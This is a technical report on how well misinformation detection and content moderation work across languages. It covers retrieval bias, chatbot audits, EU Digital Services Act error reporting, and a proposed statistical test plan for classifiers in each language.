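A system can give less reliable verdicts in one language than another solely because its search finds the right evidence less often. Suppose its model is right 90 percent of the time with the right evidence and 50 percent without it, in every language. If the search succeeds for 95 percent of English claims and 60 percent of Swahili claims, the system is right 88 percent of the time in English and 74 percent in Swahili.

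Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, measured how often a search finds an existing fact-check. They used 1,239 pairs of social media posts and fact-checked claims in many languages. Two encoders each ranked the claims by their similarity to each post. The better one ranked a correct claim first for 38.8 percent of posts and placed one in the top 20 for 88.5 percent. Even a perfect judge that read all 20 results would have found no correct claim for about one post in nine.

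The wrong claims that ranked first were often as similar to the post as the right ones. Some were retrieved repeatedly for unrelated posts, which the researchers call retrieval bias. Covid-19 and vaccines were the subject of 23 percent of the posts but 49.5 percent of the retrieved claims. That may partly reflect how many Covid-19 fact-checks exist. A fragment of computer code, stored by mistake as a claim, ranked first for 12 posts.

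Language models can improve the ranking by checking whether each retrieved claim matches the post. When Qwen3 8B did this, the top result was correct for 63.1 percent of posts, while Llama 3.1 8B left the figure at 38.9 percent. In a separate test on 16,000 pairs in 20 languages, six open models were better at matching posts and claims in the same language, with an average macro-F1 of 67.2, compared with 61.0 when the languages differed. However, the same-language and cross-language sets contained different pairs, so the gap may not be due to language alone.

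Translating the prompt from English into the language of the post lowered the average score by 4 points when the prompt had no task description, but raised it by 2 points when it had one. An earlier study, *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025), found that translating the posts and claims into English helped with low-resource languages.

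If no evidence exists in a claim's language, a system can search English sources instead. *Multi-Agent Cross-Lingual Veracity Assessment for Explainable Fake News Detection* (Irnawan, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports good results with English evidence on three sets of non-English claims about Covid-19. But English sources covered the pandemic heavily and may contain nothing about a rumour in one Hausa-speaking town.

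Harris, Ta and colleagues (2026) report in *Multimodal misinformation detection across diverse languages using RAG and LLMs* 94.6 percent accuracy for a system that searches for evidence and judges news with images in English, Chinese and Urdu. The system translates Urdu claims into English because the model's support for Urdu is limited. The Urdu news dates from 2014 to 2023 and the fake items come from fact-checking sites, so a live search could return the article that supplied the label. Accuracy may therefore be much lower on new rumours that nobody has checked.

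### Chatbots that people already use

Most popular chatbots combine a language model with web search, so they can inherit the bias of their sources. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. For each of ten false pro-China claims, they asked one neutral question and one that assumed the claim was true, in both English and Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 24 percent of the English answers and 33 percent of the Mandarin ones.

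NewsGuard attributes the difference to the sources the chatbots use. Asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence of it. In Mandarin it said yes and cited the Chinese state agency Xinhua. NewsGuard's explanation is plausible, but the audit didn't give any chatbot the same sources in both languages, so it can't rule out differences in the models themselves. Each chatbot gave 20 answers per language, so Meta AI's rise from 10 to 25 percent is a change from two answers to five. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin.

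Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* also compares answers to the same question in different languages. Its 23 audits from September 2026 tested seven models on elections, wars and foreign influence, in languages that included English, Russian, Romanian, Ukrainian, French and German. Ten of the audits used web search. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 Russian answers and for none of the 98 matching English answers. The models may not have used these sources in their answers.

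Models sometimes answered less accurately in English than in another language. Without web search, Qwen3.7 Plus correctly confirmed in Russian that a court had annulled Romania's 2024 presidential election, but denied it in English and Romanian in two of three rounds. When the question was worded differently, it confirmed the annulment in English every time. No model showed a confirmed difference between languages on two questions about American elections. Policy Genome warns that a model can also give the same wrong answer in every language, so consistency has to be checked separately from accuracy.

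Another test of chatbots, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), covered only English, so it does not show how they would perform in languages such as Mandarin or Swahili. NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude 30 questions about 15 false Russian, Chinese and Iranian narratives. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

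Answering such questions also differs from classifying an article. NPR and NewsGuard asked only about false narratives, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly, and the results include no false-positive rate. Each question covered one claim, but an article may contain twenty, which a classifier must combine into one label. Before using these results as evidence about classification, researchers would have to give the same chatbots true and false articles in several languages, require a fixed set of labels, and count how many true articles the chatbots flag.

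## EU reporting of moderation errors by language

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires the largest platforms to publish some information about how well their automated moderation performs in each official EU language. Platforms can measure this on millions of real posts, whereas researchers can test classifiers only on the datasets they have. The requirement covers all automated moderation, including of spam and nudity, so the figures are only partly about misinformation.

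### What the Act requires

Article 15(1)(e) requires online services, except micro and small firms, to report at least once a year on any automated moderation they use. They must describe the moderation, its purposes and its safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million users in the EU, to break these indicators down by "each official language of the Member States". These platforms must report every six months.

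The Act doesn't define accuracy or error, so platforms at first chose their own measures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced standard templates for data from 1 July 2025. Platforms must now report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system and explain how they calculated these figures. The very large platforms published their first reports using the templates, covering July to December 2025, in February 2026. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists a second round from August 2026.

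The templates also cover items in more than one language. For example, a German video with English subtitles counts as German if the speech breaks the rules, as English if the subtitles do, and as both if the speech and subtitles break them equally. If only the images break the rules, the video counts under no language.

### Facebook's figures for 24 languages

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers January to June 2025, the last period before the templates applied. It gives an "automation overturn rate" for each of the 24 official EU languages. This is the percentage of automatically removed content that Meta later restored. Seven of the rates are:

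| Language | Automation overturn rate |
|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| German | 18.5% |
| English | 10.7% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| Irish | 6.3% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% |

The German figure means Meta restored 18.5 of every 100 German posts its systems had removed. This is a share of removed posts, so it is not a false-positive rate.

The size of a language doesn't predict its rate. Maltese and Irish both have few speakers, but Maltese has the highest rate of the 24 languages and Irish has one of the lowest. Meta doesn't publish the number of removals behind each rate, so the Maltese figure could be based on a small number of posts.

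People may also post different kinds of content in different languages. Across all languages, Meta restored posts after 55 percent of complaints about nudity removals and 12 percent of complaints about hateful conduct removals. A language where more of the removals are for nudity could therefore have a higher overturn rate, even if the systems handled each kind of content equally well in every language.

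Meta's overall rate, for Facebook and Instagram together, is 4.1 percent, lower than the Facebook rate for any single language, so the two measures must cover different things. The overall rate may include closed accounts, which would lower it. Meta automatically closed 105 million Facebook accounts in those six months, and it restored less than 1 percent of all closed accounts after complaints.

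### Mistakes that nobody appeals

Meta calls the overturn rate a "directionally approximate" indicator, because it sometimes restores posts it had removed correctly and doesn't restore every post it removed by mistake. A wrongly removed post is usually counted only if its author complains or Meta notices the mistake itself.

This can make two equally inaccurate systems look very different. Suppose automation removes 10,000 posts in each of two languages, and 2,000 of the removals in each are wrong. In the first language, 60 percent of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and in the second only 10 percent do. If every appeal succeeds, the overturn rates are 12 percent and 2 percent. Ireland's Irish speakers are nearly all bilingual, and some may repost in English instead of appealing. The low Irish rate could reflect that, or the systems could rarely make mistakes in Irish.

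Facebook's totals leave a wide range of possible error rates. Meta removed 23.8 million ordinary posts (excluding ads and sales listings) in the EU, received 2.25 million complaints about these removals and restored 786,034 posts as a result. About 3 percent of removals were wrong if the restored posts were the only mistakes, and about 35 percent if unchallenged removals were wrong as often as challenged ones. The true share is probably between the two, since people with a good case are more likely to complain.

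Disputes that go to an outside body are even less typical. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of resolved disputes. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. That figure doesn't include people who had a good case but never complained.

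An overturn rate also leaves out posts that a system should have caught but didn't. A system that removed almost nothing in Maltese would have few decisions to overturn, even if false stories in Maltese spread freely.

Meta has information that could fill part of this gap. Before launching a new tool, Meta runs it without letting it act, and human reviewers check what it would have done. After launch, Meta audits random samples of decisions by its systems and its reviewers. These audits can find mistakes that nobody appealed, but the 2025 report gives no audit results by language.

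### Where misinformation is counted

Facebook mostly handles fact-checked misinformation by demoting it, or showing it to fewer people, and Meta reports these demotions separately from removals. Meta made 8.98 million of them in the EU in the first half of 2025, including 7.03 million by automation. It received 207,579 complaints and lifted 9,303 demotions, or 4.5 percent of the number of complaints.

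That low figure is weak evidence that the demotions were correct. Complaints amounted to 2.3 percent of misinformation demotions, compared with about 9.5 percent of removals. Authors have less reason to complain when a post stays online with a smaller audience than when it disappears.

None of these misinformation figures is broken down by language. The overturn rates reported by language count only removed content, so they exclude all 7.03 million automated demotions. Facebook's 18.5 percent overturn rate for German is therefore very weak evidence of how well its systems recognise German misinformation.

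The standard templates may not close this gap. They require separate rows for each type of system, so a platform with a dedicated misinformation classifier should report on it separately. But under the instructions, platforms report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", which they could take to exclude content they demote or label.

Meta also reports under the EU's disinformation code, whose signatories count their enforcement actions by country or language. For example, Meta counts the ads it removed for harmful health misinformation, but that count doesn't show how many of the removals were mistakes.

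### The first standard reports

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first standard reports from eight platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 languages. X covered 7, and LinkedIn apparently covered 22, although one passage of the paper lists it among the platforms that reported by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

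Snapchat says it reported by country instead of language because it generally doesn't track the language of content, or can't because of the type of content. This works poorly for countries where people use several languages. Belgium's figures, for example, would combine posts in Dutch, French and German.

The overall scores, which the platforms calculated themselves, are also hard to compare. Let A be accuracy, P precision, R recall and v the share of checked items that break the rules. The system misses v(1 − R) of all items and wrongly removes v(R/P − R). Together these make up the errors, 1 − A, which gives

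v = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published scores:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
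| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 145% |

If each platform calculated its three scores on the same set of items, nearly everything in TikTok's set broke the rules and almost nothing in YouTube's did. For Snapchat, the share of items that broke the rules would be above 100 percent, which is impossible, so its scores can't all describe the same items. They may be averages across countries or come from separate samples.

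YouTube's accuracy of 98.9 percent doesn't show that its automation catches violations, because a program that never removed anything would score about the same on a set where 1 percent of items break the rules. Its recall of 0.0015 would mean automation caught about 15 of every 10,000 violations. For ads, YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996. A gap that large may come from a difference in how YouTube defined or measured recall, as well as any difference in performance.

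Recall is still the most useful addition to the templates because it can reveal missed content. Facebook's recall of 0.52 suggests that its systems missed nearly half of what they should have caught, which no overturn rate could show. Estimating recall properly requires people to check posts that the systems left alone. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy argues that platforms should publish precision and recall because counts of removals and appeals can't show whether moderation is accurate.

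Facebook's precision of 0.96 means that about 4 percent of automated removals were wrong, close to the earlier overturn rate of 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram. If Meta calculated precision from restored content, the figure would, like the overturn rate, leave out mistakes that nobody appealed.

Researchers can't easily work out the missing language figures from the EU's public database of moderation decisions. The eight platforms submitted 630 million entries for the second half of 2025, but the Act doesn't require platforms to record the language of the content they moderated, according to *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of the database.

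### Languages without a figure

The templates have rows only for the 24 official EU languages. Platforms don't have to report error rates for Catalan, Basque, Arabic or Russian, although many people in the EU use them. The Act's own wording could cover a few more languages, such as Turkish, which is an official language of Cyprus but not of the EU.

In *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective*, a Dublin City University report published in July, Erdocia and Walsh (2026) describe a "structural protection gap". They argue that false content can circulate longest in the languages that moderators, fact-checkers and language technology serve least, and that automated moderation built mainly on larger languages may also remove legitimate posts in smaller ones. According to a project webinar they cite, one large video platform employs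 more than 15,000 moderators for English and none for Irish.

Irish is an official EU language, but nobody systematically monitors disinformation in it. Fact-checkers therefore relied on informal contacts to find an Irish-language news site belonging to Pravda, a pro-Russian network that republishes its content in dozens of languages. If a platform failed to notice links to such a site, those links would not affect its overturn rate.

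Polish is also an official EU language, but Facebook's rate for Polish covers posts from across the EU, so it doesn't measure how well the platform serves Polish speakers in Ireland. Some of them know little about Irish news or fact-checking sources. The Irish news outlet The Journal translated explanatory articles into Polish and distributed them through Polish Saturday schools, but this stopped when the project ended.

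Article 42 requires reporting of moderation staff and accuracy figures for each of the official languages. Erdocia and Walsh overlook this when they state that no major EU instrument currently requires systematic reporting by language. Their criticism applies better to the Act's separate duty to assess systemic risks. Participants in their workshop said that platforms' risk assessments rarely distinguish between languages, and that harm in a minority language had yet to trigger any enforcement.

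They recommend that platforms publish moderation results by language and hire more moderators for non-official languages. They also want platforms to allocate staff based on the risk of harm to a language community instead of its market size, and regulators to treat persistent failure to moderate non-official languages as a systemic risk.

Erdocia and Walsh also describe a stricter rule from Ecuador. Under guidelines developed with the government, courts may not use AI in cases involving speakers of Kichwa or Shuar until someone has shown that the model works as reliably in those languages as in Spanish. By contrast, the Digital Services Act lets a platform run its system first and report the errors afterwards.

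## Tests to pass before a classifier is used

A rule like Ecuador's, which requires proof of reliability before use, only works if people agree on what counts as proof. One accuracy figure isn't enough for a misinformation classifier, because it may do well on full English articles and badly on Hindi headlines. Developers need to test it on every kind of text it will receive and on articles unlike those it was trained on. They also need to decide beforehand which error rates would rule it out.

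### The test grid

The plan starts with a grid. Each cell combines a language, a degree of completeness and a kind of noise. A text can be a full article, its opening, its headline or a random excerpt, and it can be clean, misspelt, scanned or romanised. That makes 16 cells for Hindi and 12 for English, which has no romanised form.

The classifier isn't retrained for these tests, so the headline cells measure mismatched truncation. Random excerpts should be as long as the openings, so that length can't explain a difference in results. If the classifier does well on openings and badly on excerpts, it may be relying on something that only openings contain, such as a news agency's name. Some cells should also combine two problems, because a misspelt word that makes no difference in a 600-word article may change the verdict on an eight-word headline.

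People should produce the noise where possible, by retyping articles without correcting their mistakes, writing them in Latin letters, and photographing printed pages for an OCR program to read.

Each language also needs two test sets. The first contains articles written in that language and measures how often the classifier will be wrong in use. But Hindi and English articles cover different events, so a gap between the classifier's scores in the two languages could come from the topics. The second set therefore contains the same articles in both languages, half translated from Hindi into English and half from English into Hindi.

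Human translators should prepare that second set. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested, in 14 languages, 25 language models that choose between fixed options. On XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the models averaged 91.2 percent in English and 81.2 percent on human translations. They averaged 87.1 percent on a language model's translations of the same items, so machine translation understated the gap, showing about four points instead of ten.

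Results from other tasks cannot replace a misinformation test. The models in that study scored almost as well outside English as in English when sorting texts by topic, but they lost 37 points at recognising toxic text in Swahili. Identifying misinformation also depends on what a text implies, so a good topic score in Swahili is weak evidence that a model can identify misinformation in that language.

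### Checks for shortcuts

Developers can check whether a classifier relies on shortcuts by training it several times, each time leaving out some publishers, some topics, or everything after a certain date, then testing it on what was left out. Testing only on later articles reveals little. When Verma trained DistilBERT on earlier ISOT articles and tested it on later ones, its F1 was 0.992, although it had failed badly on new topics. The publishers' styles hadn't changed, so the classifier could still rely on them. Recent articles are still useful for testing large language models, which may have seen fact-checks of older ones in training.

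*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) also splits mainstream articles by political leaning, training on left-leaning sources and testing on right-leaning ones. This test would catch a classifier that treats one side's vocabulary as a sign of unreliability.

The plan also needs a second dataset, collected by other people. Developers should train the model on each dataset and test it on the other, because a model can transfer well in one direction and fail in the other, as happened in Urdu. They should also publish how many texts the classifier assigned to each label, so that readers can see whether it gave nearly all of them the same label.

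Label counts reveal a collapse but not its cause. Haroon also trained a model to recognise irony in tweets, and it gave almost every post from a debate forum the same label. Haroon blames length, because the forum posts are about 3.5 times as long. But ironic and literal tweets both averaged about 14 words, so the model had little reason to treat length as a sign of irony. (Haroon's paper also says that a technical error prevented this test from being completed, so the result itself is doubtful.)

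Comparing the average text length in each class and running two simple baselines can help identify the cause. One baseline receives only the word count, and the other receives only the publisher's name. If either matches the classifier's score on an ordinary in-domain test, that score is no evidence that the classifier uses anything else. Developers should run the same test on any other information stored with the text. In ISOT, Verma found that the subject field, with values such as "politicsNews", was enough to predict every label.

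### Labels for fragments

Fact-checkers have to reread articles that have been cut, because cutting an article can change whether it misleads. Developers could adapt the scheme in *SAFE-MR* (2026), which deals with rumours that combine images and text. It keeps the truth label and separately records whether the supplied evidence is enough to justify a decision. Annotators must judge whether it is enough without searching the web or using facts they remember.

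A fragment would then have three labels: whether the full article is true, whether the fragment is true and not misleading as it stands, and whether it contains enough to decide. In the earlier example of the drug tested in mice, the article is true, but a headline that leaves out the mice is misleading, and no one could tell that from the headline alone. A classifier should abstain on such a headline, but a test that only accepts "real" or "fake" would count that as an error.

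### How many articles each cell needs

To estimate a rate p to within a margin m at 95 percent confidence, the usual formula for the number of articles is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Estimating a false-positive rate near 5 percent with a margin of error of 2 points requires 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 457, true articles per cell. A margin of 1 point requires about 1,825. Estimating a recall near 85 percent with a margin of 4 points requires 307 false articles per cell.

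Within each language, testers can use the same 457 articles in every cell, with a different version of each article in each cell. This saves work and makes comparisons more precise, because a difference in verdict between the clean and misspelt versions can't be due to the choice of articles.

When a test uses far fewer articles, even a large gap in error rates may be due to chance. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) compared error rates by language in a moderation system that combines several kinds of input. The system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items whose language was unknown and 4 of 46 safe English items. This gap of 8 percentage points isn't statistically significant, and in a simulation, comparisons this small detected such a gap only about 11 percent of the time.

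The formula is unreliable for small samples. If a classifier flags none of 50 true articles, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, yet a classifier that wrongly flags 5 percent of true articles in the long run would also flag none of 50 about 8 percent of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends other intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and notes that the usual method doesn't apply to F1 scores. One alternative, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 3.4 to 7.4 percent if a classifier flags 23 of 457 true articles.

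### What a flag is worth when false articles are rare

In many test sets, about half the articles are false, but most real feeds contain far fewer false articles. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 articles are false, and a classifier catches 85 percent of them with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. It flags 170 of the 200 false articles and 490 of the 9,800 true ones, so only 26 percent of its 660 flags are right. Under harder test conditions, the same classifier might catch 70 percent with a false-positive rate of 15 percent. It would flag 140 false articles and 1,470 true ones, so only 9 percent of its flags would be right.

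The table shows the share of flags that are right for different shares of false articles:

| Share of articles that are false | 85% caught, 5% false positives | 70% caught, 15% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 82% |
| 25% | 85% | 61% |
| 2% | 26% | 9% |
| 1% | 15% | 5% |

Developers therefore need an estimate of how common false articles are where they plan to use the classifier. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) gives estimates for social media. Fact-checkers in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain judged random samples of posts from October 2025, with widely viewed posts more likely to be selected. Misinformation made up about 1 percent of the relevant posts on LinkedIn, 11 percent on X and 25 percent on TikTok. The samples covered only subjects prone to misinformation, such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine,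 so the share across a whole feed is probably lower.

### Calibration and thresholds in each language

A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the articles to which it gives a fake score of 0.8 really are fake. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. A program groups verdicts by confidence, finds the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the differences:

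error = Σ (share of verdicts in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If half the verdicts have a confidence of 0.95 but are right 85 percent of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.65 and are right 65 percent of the time, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) reports that wording alone can disturb calibration in language models that judge news without being trained for the task.

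A change of language can also make a classifier's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. The models that Du and colleagues tested were on average 3.5 points less accurate outside English, but their confidence fell by only 1.8 points. With a confidence threshold at which 95 percent of accepted answers were right in English, only 90 percent were right in Tamil, so the error rate among accepted answers doubled from 5 to 10 percent.

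In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. In every language, at most 8.2 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. But OpenAI's model met the threshold for 59 percent of English requests and only 36 percent of Swahili ones, so people would have to handle a much larger share of the Swahili requests. The calibration error didn't reveal this gap because it measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy in each language, not how its confidence differs between languages.

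Neither study tested misinformation, so the effects may be a different size for misinformation classifiers. They are still a good reason to check each threshold in each language.

#### Setting a threshold

Temperature scaling can improve calibration without retraining. It divides the classifier's weighted sum by a number, the temperature, before converting it into a score. A sum of 4 normally gives a score of 0.98, but a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.88. The articles' ranking by score stays the same. Du and colleagues chose a temperature for each language using 500 labelled items and reduced the calibration error from 4.1 to 2.9 percent. Reusing the English temperature made the models underconfident in other languages.

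Developers can also choose a threshold directly from labelled examples. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) does this for a simple model that sorts news by topic in 16 African languages. The target was for at most 10 percent of all articles to receive a wrong automatic label, with people handling the uncertain ones. A single threshold for all languages met this target on average, but only 79.5 percent of the automatic labels in Somali were right. A separate Somali threshold raised that to 94.4 percent, but it also raised the share of Somali articles sent to people from 9.5 to 42.9 percent.

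The same method can limit false positives. Suppose a classifier should flag at most 5 percent of true Somali articles. Developers score 200 true Somali articles, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and flag a new article only if its score is above the 191st. Averaged over many samples of 200, this flags just under 5 percent of new true articles. With any one sample, the real rate could be from about 2 to 8 percent, so developers still need to check the rate on the separate set of 457.

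Vangala and Navya conclude that 100 to 200 labels per language are enough, but Yao and colleagues often needed 300 or more, partly because they wanted a stronger guarantee. Vangala and Navya's target holds on average over many samples. Yao and colleagues wanted 90 percent confidence that one particular threshold would keep errors among accepted answers to 5 percent. With 300 labels, they could certify such a threshold in 63 and 55 percent of attempts on two of the models, and in 11 percent on the third. When they chose the lowest threshold that met the limit in the sample, the error rate on new items exceeded the limit about half the time, even with 500 labels, so developers should set the threshold somewhat higher.

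The labelled articles also have to resemble the ones the classifier will receive. Vangala and Navya used one official part of a tweet dataset to set thresholds for classifying sentiment, then tested them on another part. For Moroccan Arabic, the result on their measure was 80 percent instead of the intended 90.

### When to give no verdict

A classifier can abstain and pass a text to a person when the text is too short, is in an untested language or gets an uncertain score. The grid helps set these limits. For example, if false positives rise sharply in the headline cells, the program can refuse any text below a minimum length.

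A classifier's confidence alone is a poor guide to whether it has labelled unfamiliar text correctly. With one confidence threshold for all languages, Vangala and Navya's sentiment model labelled 9 percent of tweets in Oromo and 17 percent in Tigrinya, two languages missing from its training data. Those labels were right 34 and 38 percent of the time, respectively, about as often as guesses among three options would be. Blocking untested languages outright is safer, although language identification programs also make more mistakes in small languages.

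Asking a large language model to abstain may not work well either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites evidence that large models tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when they have too little context, and that their stated confidence is unreliable.

Abstaining also creates more work for human reviewers. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) tested a hate-speech system on clean English posts and on code-mixed versions of them. The system wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of harmless posts in the clean versions and 10.4 percent in the code-mixed ones. Abstaining on low-confidence code-mixed posts cut this to 3.2 percent, but people then had to review 41.7 percent of the posts instead of 29.7 percent. Another rule, based on disagreement instead of confidence, sent 35.5 percent to people and let fewer hateful posts through, but wrongly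 flagged 4.6 percent of harmless ones.

Developers should report how many texts received a verdict alongside the accuracy of those verdicts, since a program can raise its accuracy by refusing hard cases. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) reports 97.8 percent accuracy for a system that withheld a verdict on 6 of 95 claims. The system was right on 87 of the 89 claims it judged, and its accuracy falls to 92 percent if the six withheld verdicts count as failures.

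People may also misread an abstention as reassurance. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) found in an experiment that doctors who were told the AI had abstained missed significantly more true cases. Fact-checkers might likewise assume that an article without a verdict is probably fine, so the test should include the people who will use the results.

### The worst cell beside the average

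Suppose 90 percent of a platform's articles are in English and 10 percent are in Hindi, and a classifier's false-positive rate is 4 percent for English and 20 percent for Hindi. The overall rate is 5.6 percent, which looks acceptable even though the classifier flags one in five true Hindi articles. Developers should therefore publish the result for the worst-performing group beside the average.

Tests need to measure both false positives and false negatives in each language, because a classifier that never flags anything in Hindi has a false-positive rate of zero but misses all the misinformation in Hindi. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues for judging both kinds of error together for each language community, and notes that published figures for gaps between groups usually leave out the uncertainty from small samples.

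When many cells are tested, the worst one will look bad partly by chance. If the true rate of false positives were 5 percent in each of 40 independent cells of 457 articles, the highest measured rate would typically be about 7 percent. Developers should retest a slightly bad cell on new articles before rejecting a classifier because of it.

### Pass marks for ranking and for removal

The acceptable error rates depend on what happens to flagged articles. If the classifier only decides which articles human fact-checkers read first, even a weak one can help. In the example with 2 percent false articles, the 660 flagged articles include 170 false ones, while 660 chosen at random would include about 13. The weaker classifier flags 1,610 articles, of which 140 are false, compared with about 32 in a random selection of the same size. *Show Me the Work* (2025), based on interviews with fact-checkers,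 describes finding claims to check as a relatively low-stakes task because fact-checkers can compare several tools.

A reasonable pass mark for ranking is that, in every language, the top of the list contains clearly more false articles than a random selection or a list sorted by length. The top should be as many articles as the team can read. Each language also needs its own list, because if the classifier gives lower scores to Hindi articles, a shared list would push them to the bottom, where nobody would read them. Fact-checkers should also read some randomly chosen articles to find the kinds of falsehood that the classifier misses.

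Automatic removal needs a far stricter limit on false positives because no person checks the verdict first. Suppose at least 90 percent of removals must be right. If 2 percent of 10,000 articles are false and the classifier catches 85 percent of those, it could wrongly remove only about 19 of the 9,800 true articles, a false-positive rate of 0.2 percent. To show this with 95 percent confidence, it would have to make no mistakes on about 1,550 true articles in each cell where it may remove text.

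A higher threshold makes this easier to achieve but lets more false articles through. In January 2025, Zuckerberg said Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before removing content and would therefore catch less. The misinformation classifiers in earlier sections rarely exceeded 80 percent accuracy on datasets that other people had built, so at best they could be considered for ranking articles.

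### Cheaper tests for small languages

One objection to these tests is that they require more labor and money than is available for most small languages. The fixed sets need 457 true and 307 false articles per language. Checking them at an hour each would take one person about 19 weeks, not counting any work on fragments. If only 2 percent of articles are false, finding 307 by random sampling would also mean checking about 15,000. Some fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* couldn't afford the paid versions of their tools.

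Samples of this size are possible with funding, even in a fairly small language. In Science Feedback's study, which covered four countries including Slovakia, one fact-checker in each country labelled 500 posts from each of six platforms, and a second checked 100 from each. But articles usually take longer to check than social media posts, and many languages have no fact-checking organisation.

Rejecting a bad classifier takes much less work than approving a good one. If a classifier flags 15 of the first 100 true articles, the 95 percent interval for its false positive rate runs from about 9 to 23 percent, so it fails a 5 percent limit. Developers can start with translated articles, because a classifier that fails on those is unlikely to do well on native ones. They can also start with 7 of the 16 cells, changing only completeness or only noise, then add the combination they expect to be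 hardest.

Checking a sample of the classifier's verdicts also reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose it flags 660 of 10,000 articles in a live feed. Fact-checkers read 100 of the flagged articles and find 26 false, and read 200 of the others and find 1 false. At those rates, about 172 of the flagged articles and 47 of the rest are false. The estimated false-positive rate is (660 − 172) / (10,000 − 219), or 5.0 percent. For this feed, the margin of error is only about 0.6 percentage points because the total number of flags is known.

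The recall estimate of 79 percent is much less certain. Finding one false article in 200 is compatible with anything from about 1 to 257 missed articles, so the true recall could be as low as 40 percent. The scaling step is also essential. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which describes a similar design for labelling grievances in text, warns that pooling such samples in arbitrary proportions doesn't estimate anything well defined.

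A language model could label the remaining articles, and testers could use human labels on a small sample to correct its average error. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) studies how much can be gained by combining human and automatic evaluation. The gain will be small if the language model labels articles in a language poorly, which is likely for the languages where cheaper tests are most needed. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes human evaluation of at least some texts in each language.

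If even a reduced test is too expensive, developers can limit what the classifier does in that language. They could let it rank articles for people to read but never remove any, or they could wait to use it in that language until someone has collected enough articles to test it.
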